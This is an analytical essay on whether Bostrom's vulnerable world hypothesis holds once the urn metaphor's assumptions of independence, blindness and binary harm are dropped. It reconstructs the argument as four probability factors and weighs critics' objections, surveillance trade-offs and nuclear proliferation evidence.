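# Does the vulnerable world hypothesis survive without the urn model's simplifying assumptions?

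## The hypothesis, the urn and the three disputed assumptions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that if people keep inventing things, they will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance have by then become far stronger than they are today. Others had worried about this before him, but the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knew of no earlier in-depth treatment.

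If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, there is a reason to want mass surveillance and something close to a world government. Bostrom calls this a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other considerations may still outweigh. Several of his critics object that real invention isn't like drawing balls from an urn, the metaphor he used to introduce the hypothesis.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, which is a large part of why only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote.

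Bostrom's thought experiment changes one fact, so that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees at once that he must keep this secret, but he can't. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. Even if he gets the US government to close the physics departments, some of the expelled physicists guess the reason, employees at the government laboratories let things slip, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently.

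The government could try to control the materials instead. Nobody would agree to give up glass and batteries beforehand, though they might after a few cities had been destroyed. Even then, shards of glass would be scattered across the landscape and batteries would be left in people's attics. In the milder of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. In the worse one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb, but the knowledge would still be available to the next society that learned to make glass.

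The physics of this story is false, but the point is that nobody could have known that in 1933. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, agrees that there was no reason in principle why household ingredients could not have triggered a chain reaction. Nielsen adds a calculation that makes the story a little less fanciful. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 if bought as electricity at about five cents a kilowatt-hour. The expense of a bomb therefore lies in the fissile material and the engineering, which are hard because of particular facts about nuclei that happened to turn out in humanity's favour. We cannot infer from one counterfactual how often such facts turn out the other way.

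### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A person can accept this and still expect civilization to survive, because development could stop or the world could leave that condition. In his definition, Bostrom gives no date and doesn't specify a probability for "extremely likely".

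The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Well-run states still have murders.
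- Limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. The world has a large number of actors with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them want money, power or convenience, and a few want destruction.

Those few people, the apocalyptic residual, would bring civilization down even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom suggests ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and would not be deterred.

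Even so small a share could matter. Suppose it is exactly one in a million, and that the people able to use some world-destroying weapon are a random sample of humanity. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual is about 0.1%. If a million have it, the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is above 99.99%. The sample would not really be random, since people with rare skills tend to have jobs, colleagues and something to lose, but the number of people with the ability still clearly matters a great deal. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual by making people nicer would cut the risk from such weapons by perhaps only 5 or 10%. His reason is that, although one willing user would be enough for some weapons, nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many a given weapon would need before it devastated civilization.

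Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom calculates that this is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and he puts the fall in world GDP during the Great Depression at 15% or less. In a critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok lists the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10% of the people then alive, among the closest that people have come to devastation.

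The bar is high by historical standards but well below extinction. Bostrom chose it to mark the point at which the consequences of staying in the semi-anarchic condition become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. For example, someone who hates surveillance might accept a good deal of it to prevent a billion deaths. Bostrom also sketches a stricter variant that concerns only existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. An argument that humanity would survive some disaster counts against that variant but may not affect the main hypothesis.

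### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a world could be vulnerable into four types, each with a nickname.

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
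- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and devastates civilization by accident when people who expected it to be worthwhile go ahead and use it.

The dispute over the urn is mainly about Type 1. Defenders have a Type 1 technology in mind when they answer that a single easily made destructive technology would be enough. Nielsen calls much the same thing "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are close to ungovernable. The other types depend more on how states and markets behave, or on an accident, and a critic of the urn can leave them aside at first.

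Bostrom allows a Type 1 technology to be harder to make if it is more destructive, and less destructive if it is easier to make. He imagines a nuclear device that a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. That might not count, because most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that kills billions from a single release would count even if it took the same team just as long to make, since one success anywhere is enough. He also imagines a bomb that an average person could make without much trouble. Nobody could easily destroy civilization alone with such bombs, but hundreds of people, without coordinating, might each destroy a city. The danger of a technology therefore depends on who can get hold of it as well as on its physics, and it can change when the surrounding world changes.

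### The urn

Bostrom pictures human creativity as a hand drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody can put a ball back. So far the hand has drawn mostly white balls, a fair number of grey ones and no black ones, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than good policy. He uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

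Bostrom reasons that if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it. This reasoning requires a fixed stock of balls and many draws, but no particular odds on any one draw.

This picture is easily confused with a lottery in which every new invention has the same small chance of being fatal. If the chance were one in a thousand, civilization would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand draws and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. What Tabarrok calls the standard urn model is close to this lottery, with balls drawn one at a time and colours that are random and independent of each other. In *Drawing blanks and winning* (2024), Engler and Fischer set out to quantify the risk of global catastrophe from human ingenuity, using Bostrom's urn comparison as their starting point.

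Bostrom also states the hypothesis in two ways. He first introduces it as the idea that the urn holds at least one black ball, then gives a more precise version that refers to "a set of capabilities" instead of balls. David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that even a proof that no single technology destroys its inventors by default would not refute the precise version, because several harmless-looking technologies might do the damage together. An objection to the black ball version therefore may not apply to the precise one.

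### Independence, blindness and binary harm

No critic lists everything wrong with the urn model. The three assumptions below, and their names, are reconstructed from criticisms that different people made separately.

Independence is the assumption that we can't infer the danger of one technology from the danger of another, and that one technology doesn't change how dangerous another is. Real inventions often do change each other's danger. A good vaccine, for example, makes a virus less dangerous. The order of inventions matters too. Sandberg observes that little required vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and that if vaccines had come first, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics.

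Tabarrok calls the standard urn "obviously an unrealistic description of technological progress". If draws were independent, no earlier invention could make a later one safer, and Tabarrok points out that this contradicts Bostrom's proposed escape, which is to exit the semi-anarchic default condition. This seems right as a criticism of the urn, and Bostrom's broad use of "technology" strengthens it, because a better system of government counts as a ball, and drawing it would make others less dangerous. But the formal definition of the hypothesis already allows for the exit in its "unless" clause. Tabarrok also argues, more ambitiously, that dangerous technologies generally have technological antidotes, which is a claim about the world rather than the metaphor.

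Blindness is the assumption that nobody can tell how dangerous a technology is before someone invents it. Bostrom's own story includes a counterexample, Szilard, who saw in 1933 that an atomic bomb was possible, twelve years before the first one exploded. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats technological evolution as essentially random. He would rather map which technologies lead to which, so that people can spot the black balls and avoid drawing them. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's policy proposals, not as a refutation of the hypothesis.

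People's foresight is also limited. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their thermonuclear bomb would yield 6 megatons, give or take 2. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would contribute nothing. People with bad intentions can use foresight too. Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from a better understanding of nature, which lets someone direct the search, rather than from chance. Someone searching at random might take a very long time to find the one terrible arrangement of ordinary materials that an expert could go looking for. Dropping the assumption of blindness could therefore raise the estimated risk as well as lower it.

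Binary harm is the assumption that each technology either devastates civilization or does not, with nothing that matters in between. Nuclear weapons don't fit this assumption, since their use could mean anything from one ruined city to a war that kills billions. Bostrom acknowledges partial harm by including grey balls in the urn, but the informal hypothesis depends only on whether there is a black one.

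Manheim comes closest to a named critic of this assumption, though he does not use the term. He argues that white and grey balls can accumulate until civilization collapses, even if no black ball is ever drawn. Farms that once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals now depend on satellite positioning, chip factories and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can spread. He presents this as an addendum to Bostrom's hypothesis, another way for the world to be vulnerable, so his objection to the urn gives little reason to think the world is safe. Bostrom's typology also accommodates accumulation better than the urn does, because Type 2b consists of small harms that add up.

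Bostrom concedes in a footnote on his first page that the urn metaphor has important limitations, and he later revises it. He does so when discussing differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He admits that this policy makes little sense if the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise, so he gives the balls textures that hint at their colours. He also ties some of them together with strings or elastic bands, so that drawing one drags out others. He makes the urn tubular, because some inventions must come before others, and replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. Given these revisions, Ćirković's complaint that Bostrom almost never departs from the black-ball picture is a little unfair. However, Bostrom does not work out how the textures and strings change the chance of devastation.

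Bostrom also does not say how large that chance was to begin with. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a version for general readers by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, takes the same position. The economist Robin Hanson noticed Bostrom's restraint in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) but remained sceptical of the wider alarm, because he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive over time.

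This makes Bostrom's position harder to attack than it first looks. A critic who shows only that the hypothesis is uncertain agrees with him. A stronger objection has to give reasons to think devastation unlikely, and it isn't enough to show that the balls are tied together, differ in texture or come in shades of grey. Links between inventions would make the world safer if they meant that vaccines reliably arrived before an engineered plague, but the mere existence of links may not. Do the objections to the urn make devastation less likely, or do they only show that the urn is a poor model?

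## The defenders' reply, stated as an argument

Defenders of the vulnerable world hypothesis can agree with most of the complaints about the urn. Inventions do affect one another, people can sometimes see a danger coming, and harm comes in degrees. They reply that none of this matters much, because a single weapon that was destructive enough and easy enough to make would ruin civilization whatever else was in the urn.

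The argument below is a reconstruction from what Bostrom, Nielsen and others have written, because no single text sets it out step by step. It deals with Type 1 technologies, the "easy nukes" kind.

1. Existence: there is a possible technology so destructive, and so easy to make and use, that individuals or small groups could devastate civilization with it.
2. Reach: if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire this technology.
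3. Misuse: in the semi-anarchic default condition, enough of the people who have it will use it destructively before anyone has deployed an adequate defence.
4. Harm: the damage will reach Bostrom's threshold of devastation.

It follows that if development continues and the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, civilization will be devastated. If the premises are very probable but not certain, the conclusion is somewhat less probable than any of them.

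None of the four premises mentions independence, blindness or binary harm. The existence premise concerns one technology, so the colours of the other balls don't affect it. The reach premise is true whether people find the technology by accident or pursue it knowingly. The harm premise does contain a threshold, but this doesn't imply that anything below it is harmless, just as a speed limit of 100 doesn't imply that driving at 99 is perfectly safe.

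The defender, who calls these assumptions idealizations, is right that they are not premises and that the argument keeps its form without them. But a premise can still be less likely if one of the assumptions is false. If the research that makes engineered viruses possible also tends to produce vaccines against them, then independence is false and the misuse premise is less likely. If physicists can see an easy bomb coming and agree to work on something else, then blindness is false and the reach premise is less likely.

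Brewer (2022), a critic of Bostrom, also states the hypothesis without the urn. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* gives three premises: the information needed to cause a global catastrophe is sufficiently available, the means are sufficiently available, and some people want to cause one. Brewer adds that Bostrom would not commit himself to this argument. Her version has no separate step for defence, so it is unclear where a good vaccine would fit, unless "sufficiently" covers it.

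### Where the premises come from

Bostrom's revised urn is the best evidence that he does not depend on the simple one, though he did not revise it to answer critics, so using the revisions as a reply is part of the reconstruction. Textured balls give people a chance to recognize a black one and leave it alone, which makes the reach premise less likely. Strings between balls could work either way, since harmless research might lead to a weapon and dangerous research might lead to its own remedy. The tubular shape puts some balls out of reach until others have come out, which may delay a black one. The crowd of prospectors makes restraint harder, because someone else can still take a ball that a careful prospector leaves behind. In a footnote, Bostrom describes the scientific ethos as extracting every ball as quickly as possible and showing it to everyone.

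None of these changes concerns binary harm. Bostrom deals with degrees of harm elsewhere, when he imagines a new technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He suggests that the true figure could be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive, perhaps with roughly equal probability.

Nielsen reached a similar position without using an urn model, and did most of his work on "recipes for ruin" before reading Bostrom's paper. To show that such a recipe is possible under actual physics, he describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide,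 which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. The inhabitants would have had no reason to expect this, and their ignorance had been their main protection.

This is a good argument that the existence premise could be true of some planet, but not that it is true of ours. Nielsen also complicates the defenders' reply. He once thought that the existence of a recipe for ruin depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He came to think this too simple, because whether a given molecule could start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. Even the existence premise therefore depends partly on a technology's surroundings, which include other inventions.

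Jeffrey Ladish makes the boldest version of the argument in a blog post, *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*. He argues that if people keep developing new technologies, they will find a "black marble", and that without better international coordination the result will be extinction. Bostrom claims much less. He sets a threshold far lower than extinction and does not assert that the hypothesis is true.

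In a Facebook exchange that Ladish later posted, Robin Hanson objected that "will" was much too strong a word. Ladish granted that his conclusion fails if technology stops developing in key areas such as computing and biotechnology. Hanson replied that the argument assumes something much stronger than improving technology. Ladish agreed that he was assuming that, as technology improves, people will discover some self-sustaining process that kills everyone, such as an engineered organism or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Hanson called this out of line with all prior experience of technology. Ladish agreed, but thought it was in line with evolution, where new kinds of organism sometimes replace old ones. Hanson's objections had made explicit the existence premise, which had been left unstated in the phrase "if technology continues".

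Ladish also said he could imagine technology failing to become that dangerous within 100 to 500 years, but would be quite surprised if it had not done so within 1,000 to 100,000. Anyone who accepts this should give the reach premise very different probabilities for the next century and for the next 100,000 years. Bostrom's definition gives no date, so it doesn't settle which period matters.

A reader of the post then asked how the conclusion would change if the metaphor was inaccurate, since research is more targeted than a random draw. Ladish replied that the urn is very simplified, but that he likes it because it is so hard to model the effects of a technology before anyone has invented it. His defence still assumes that researchers largely can't foresee what they will get, so it is weaker than the one in the numbered premises, which doesn't need that assumption.

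### Existence is not enough

The shortest version of the reply is that the hypothesis requires only one such technology to exist. Bostrom's informal statement that the urn contains at least one black ball suggests this reading. In his abstract, he describes a vulnerable world as one with some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly gets devastated by default. His formal definition also includes the claim that people will attain the dangerous capabilities if development continues.

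These claims are not equivalent, because civilization could survive even if a recipe for ruin exists. The recipe might depend on physics that nobody works out before progress levels off. People might discover it twenty years after a cheap defence had spread everywhere. Or it might stay so difficult that only a few hundred specialists could ever use it, none of whom wanted to.

A simple way to keep the steps apart is to give each premise a probability and multiply. The running example uses these four factors:

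| Factor | What it is the probability of | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| e | a dangerous enough technology exists | 0.5 |
| r | people reach it, given that it exists | 0.8 |
| w | misuse begins before a defence is deployed, given that people reach it | 0.5 |
| d | the harm reaches the devastation threshold, given all of the above | 0.5 |

The chance of devastation by this route is e × r × w × d, or 10%. The values are invented to make the arithmetic easy. They assume the semi-anarchic default condition, so a world with strong global governance would need different ones.

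Multiplying the factors doesn't assume that inventions are independent, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, however closely A and B are connected.

Independence would enter the argument only if someone filled in the table carelessly. Suppose a technology certainly exists and people are careful in half of all possible futures. In those futures they reach the technology 60% of the time and always have a defence ready before anyone misuses it. In the other half they are careless, always reach it, and suffer misuse before a defence is ready 80% of the time. Out of every 100 futures, people therefore reach the technology in 80 and misuse comes first in 40, so w is 50%. Averaging the two misuse rates would give 40%, which is too low because careless futures make up more than half of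 those in which people reach the technology. Any estimate of w must allow for the possibility that whatever makes people more likely to reach a technology also makes them more likely to misuse it.

### Strict and weak versions

For the hypothesis to be true by Bostrom's definition, the total must be high enough to make devastation "extremely likely". His variant for existential catastrophe changes the severity of the outcome but not its required probability. The distinction between a strict and a weak version, which concerns probability, is also a reconstruction. In the strict version, some attainable technology makes devastation extremely likely by default, while in the weak version, some possible technology would make devastation a serious risk.

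Suppose an easily made weapon certainly exists, and that if anyone develops it, someone will certainly misuse it before there is a defence and cause enough harm to count as devastation. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that people refrain from ever developing it. Then e, w and d are all 1, r is 0.7, and the chance of devastation is 70%. Few people would call that extremely likely, so the strict version is false in this case. But a 70% chance of losing over a billion people is a serious risk, so the weak version still stands.

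This example works only if the restraint happens within the semi-anarchic default condition. If people held back because a new world authority made them, the "unless" clause in Bostrom's definition would already cover the case. Restraint could instead come from scientists deciding not to publish, as Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to do. Technological development as a whole could also continue while people left one branch alone. Bostrom thinks that giving up research in general is a non-starter, but that it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous directions. A defender of the strict version would probably dispute the 30% instead, because the restraint has to last forever and a single breach would defeat it.

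The strict version holds only if all four factors are very high. If "extremely likely" means at least 95% and the factors are equal, each must be at least about 98.7%. The weak version claims only a serious risk, and if that means at least 10%, each factor needs to be only about 56%. A modest objection to any one step can therefore defeat the strict version, while the weak version may still hold after several.

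However, the weak version is true if some possible technology would be dangerous once people had it, even if they will almost certainly never get it. With r at 0.01, the total in the running example falls to about 0.1%, and the weak version is still true. The reply that one dangerous technology is enough works best for this version, which is also the least useful for predicting what will happen.

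Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He deliberately did not define it as simply the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. A critic who refutes the strict version of Bostrom's hypothesis may therefore have moved only a short way toward the friendly end. If the chance of devastation turned out to be 70%, for example, it would be a mistake to conclude that the world is friendly.

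### A pathogen that masks could stop

In the comments under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok and one of his readers disagreed about what counts as a black ball. Tabarrok had argued that even if a pathogen capable of killing billions existed, mass surveillance would not be necessary, because very good vaccines, protective equipment such as masks, or genetic improvements to the immune system would also be enough.

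The commenter thought this reasonable but not really a disagreement with Bostrom. Calling a technology a Type 1 black ball assumes that it devastates civilization by default, so masks would not prevent that. It also assumes that many people can get hold of the technology, so something like mass surveillance is needed to stop them in time. If masks would have stopped the pathogen, it was not a black ball. Tabarrok answered that in that case surveillance is necessary only by definition.

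The commenter is right about Bostrom's wording, because a pathogen that ordinary masks keep in check does not make devastation extremely likely. But Bostrom also says that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes reasonably affordable. The same pathogen might then be a black ball in one decade but not the next, or never be one if good masks came first. We therefore cannot tell whether a technology is a black ball just from knowing how to make it. We also have to predict how people will use it and how well others will defend themselves.

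Defining a black ball by its outcome makes black balls less likely to exist and leaves the total risk in the four-factor calculation unchanged. In the running example, e is the probability that a dangerous enough recipe exists, and the later factors cover what people do with it. Under the outcome definition, misuse and devastation follow automatically once people reach a black ball, so w and d both become 1. But only a quarter of the original recipes (0.5 × 0.5) would have led to devastation if people reached them, so e falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The total is 0.125 × 0.8 × 1 × 1, which is still 10%.

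Switching definitions partway through an argument can give the wrong answer, even though the choice of definition doesn't change how dangerous the world is. A defender might argue that recipes for ruin probably exist, citing easy nukes and magnesium sand to make 0.5 seem reasonable, and then point out that a black ball devastates civilization by definition. This combines the high value of e with w and d set to 1. The result is 40%, which is four times too high, and nobody has offered evidence for the difference.

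The same switch can make good objections seem irrelevant. Suppose a critic argues that masks will arrive in time, or that almost nobody who could make the pathogen would want to release it. These are naturally objections to the misuse premise. But if the defender defines black balls by outcome, these objections become objections to the existence premise, because they are reasons to think that no technology has that outcome. The defender cannot then complain that the critic has not argued against that premise.

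Tabarrok made a similar argument from the other side. His essay assumes that dangerous technologies have antidotes, and another commenter objected that an antidote might be discovered but not deployed everywhere in time. Tabarrok replied that his premise holds if an antidote is defined as a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball when the two arrive together. The premise does hold under that definition, but we still need a reason to believe that every danger has such an antidote.

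Both sides would do better to use the physical description, in which a recipe is dangerous if it is cheap, easy and very destructive when nobody defends against it. Questions about masks and murderers can then stay in w, where it is easier to see what evidence would answer them. Nielsen's point about immune systems means the separation will never be perfectly clean, but we can fix the surroundings at the start and count any later defence under w. For example, we can ask whether a recipe would be dangerous to people with today's immunity and equipment.

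### Is the claim trivial or untestable?

A sceptic might say that "some possible technology would be terrible" is too obviously true to be interesting. Bostrom uses "technology" so broadly that the range of possible technologies is enormous, and it would be odd if none of them were terrible. A sceptic might also say that nothing could refute the claim, because however many harmless inventions people make, a black ball could still be left in the urn. Tabarrok writes that statistics cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true until people either draw a black ball or empty the urn.

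Both criticisms seem fair when applied to a bare existence claim. But the untestability charge is less damaging than it sounds, because evidence can make such a claim more or less likely even if it can't refute it. For example, no number of lifeless planets would refute the claim that there is life elsewhere in the universe, but astronomers can still learn things that change its probability.

The better answer is that the full argument goes well beyond the existence claim, and we can judge its other premises by asking what a technology costs to make, how much skill it requires, how many people have that skill and how quickly a defence could spread. Brewer notes that doing something terrible seems quite feasible today, and some people want to, but it keeps not happening. She infers that causing a global catastrophe is harder than it looks, or that the people who want to are less competent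 than we imagine, or that current prevention works better than we imagine. Any of these would be a reason to lower at least one of the factors. She accepts that a few decades of experience are a poor guide to risks over centuries, so this evidence may be weak, but it could not bear on an untestable claim at all.

These answers also address the charge that the existence claim is trivial. The possibility of something very destructive is nearly trivial, but it is far from trivial that ordinary people will be able to make it, that nobody will have a defence ready, and that enough of them will use it. The more of these conditions a defender includes in the meaning of "exists", the less obvious the claim becomes.

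Nielsen instead defends the hypothesis by arguing that a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. For most of his life he implicitly believed that the world was friendly and that people should pursue science aggressively, limiting only obviously harmful applications such as leaded gasoline. Taking Bostrom's hypothesis seriously has made him doubt that this principle should hold forever. Bostrom likewise says that his main contribution is a set of concepts for noticing important possibilities, not a proof that the hypothesis is true. This is a good reason to study the question, but we would need at least a rough idea of how likely the hypothesis is to be true before putting cameras in people's homes.

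### Why the probability matters

Bostrom thinks so too. He writes that the strength of the reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In his essay, Tabarrok attributes to Bostrom the stronger view that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires continuously watching and controlling everyone on earth. This is a misreading, as the commenter who raised the point about masks told Tabarrok.

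The measures Bostrom describes are drastic. In his most intensive example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and audio for AI to analyse. If the software detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the feed and can send the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots or be used to impose one ideology on everyone, and does not say whether it would be worth it overall.

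His rule of proportionality needs a small correction. In its strict form, the hypothesis is a yes-or-no claim about a probability. Someone certain that the chance of devastation was exactly 70% would have to say that the strict version was false. Read literally, the rule would then give that person no reason to want stronger governance, which is absurd. It makes more sense to weight the reason for stronger governance by the chance of devastation in the default condition, which the four factors are used to estimate, and by how much a given policy would reduce that chance.

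For example, a surveillance system that halved the 10% chance of devastation in the running example would remove five percentage points of risk. Brewer worries that such a system could lead to lasting totalitarianism, which might itself be a global catastrophe. If there were a 2% chance of that, and totalitarianism were about as bad as the devastation, the system would still be worth having on these numbers, leaving aside its other drawbacks.

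If a critic shows that defences nearly always arrive in time, w falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the chance of devastation falls to 1%. The same system then removes only half a percentage point of risk while adding two, which makes it a bad idea even though the critic has not disputed that the dangerous technology exists.

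## Whether such a technology is likely to exist

The reply that one dangerous technology is enough depends mostly on the premise that such a technology exists. The running example uses 0.5 for the probability of this, e, but that number is invented. If the other three factors stay the same, the chance of devastation is a fifth of e. Someone who thinks such a technology almost certainly exists and sets e at 0.9 gets 18%, while someone who sets it at 0.05 gets 1%.

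A Type 1 technology has to be physically possible, hugely destructive and easy to make. Much of the evidence that people offer for a high probability that one exists comes from technologies that are either hugely destructive, like hydrogen bombs, or easy to make, like petrol bombs. More examples of either kind don't show that a single technology could be both.

### The argument from contingency

Bostrom's easy nukes story is also an argument about whether such a technology could exist, since nobody in 1933 could have ruled out an easily made nuclear bomb. In the version from his TED talk *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), baking sand in a microwave oven sets off the explosion.

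No known law of nature makes mass destruction difficult in general. Energy is cheap, as Nielsen's electricity calculation showed, and a finished weapon can cost less than the same amount of energy bought as electricity. Nielsen cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for the American B83 bomb, or about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. He also thinks intuition is a poor guide to how hard mass destruction is. The Hiroshima bomb brought together two inert bodies of material, each small enough for one person to carry, and someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would hardly expect that to destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

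This argument works well against anyone who denies that a recipe for ruin exists because they can't imagine how it would work, but it doesn't tell us how common such recipes are. Bostrom says we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. But they were always hard to make, even before we knew it, and this one case tells us very little about how many technologies would be ruinous, just as eating one harmless mushroom tells us very little about what share of mushrooms is poisonous.

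The argument from contingency also loses its force where people have since worked out the physics. Bostrom recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, had the idea investigated. The calculations indicated that ignition would not happen, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. The argument therefore gives us reason to worry only about parts of nature that people still understand poorly, and nobody knows how dangerous those parts are.

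Physics arguably gave some reason to expect that easy bombs would be unlikely. Atomic nuclei repel one another, and making two of them react usually takes thousands of times more energy per particle than a flame provides. This was roughly why Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard's chain reaction avoided the problem by using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. Rutherford had a good general reason to expect difficulty, but it did not apply to neutrons. I think general reasons of that kind should therefore lower e somewhat, but not to zero.

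Humanity's survival so far rules out only the recipes that lightning, volcanoes or kitchen accidents would have hit upon. It leaves open those that are hard to discover but easy to carry out, which are the ones Bostrom's hypothesis needs. Some people argue more broadly that no such recipe can exist, because if one were trivial, something would have set it off already and nobody would be here to discuss it. They have used this argument to dismiss ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen finds the argument reasonable up to a point, but his distinction between chance and directed search applies here too. Even billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways that water molecules can arrange themselves.

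Contingency weakly supports the claim that such a technology exists, but not the claim that it would be easy to make, because the bomb in the story is both easy to make and destructive only by assumption. We have to look at real weapons to learn whether the two properties go together in practice.

### Hanson's missing trend

Hanson's complaint in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* about missing data was a reply to people in the technology industry who warned that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. He later added a 2012 remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

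He also added a comment from Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is evidence that such a technology would not be easy to make. Weapons have become far more destructive, but mostly for organizations that can pay for them. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. That is fair, but stealing a warhead doesn't give other people a method they can repeat.

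A more serious weakness is that a sudden jump can follow a smooth trend. In early 1945, a chart of the most powerful bomb dropped to date would not have predicted the more than thousandfold increase that August. Hanson could answer that even this jump took the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The missing trend should therefore make us doubt that destructive power is gradually becoming available to everyone, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery.

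Hanson also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. This is a good reason to be careful about acting on a small value of e, but it isn't evidence that e is smaller.

### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb has spread much further than the bomb itself. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts how Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published this in 1974, which prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well. Bostrom writes that no non-state group is believed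 to have ever had a nuclear weapon.

A nuclear weapon is as hard to build as its hardest requirement is to meet, so half a century of leaking designs has not made one easy to build. AI may make the remaining design knowledge easier to get. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) modelled how this could affect the spread of nuclear weapons among states. They treat it as a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others detect it.

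Concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50. The chance of detecting a programme depends on the gap between the two scores. It is a little over half when they are level, about 90% when detection leads by five or six points, and never less than 10%. The concealment score rises along an S-shaped curve, at a speed that depends on progress in AI, and levels off at 120. The detection score rises in two steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh.

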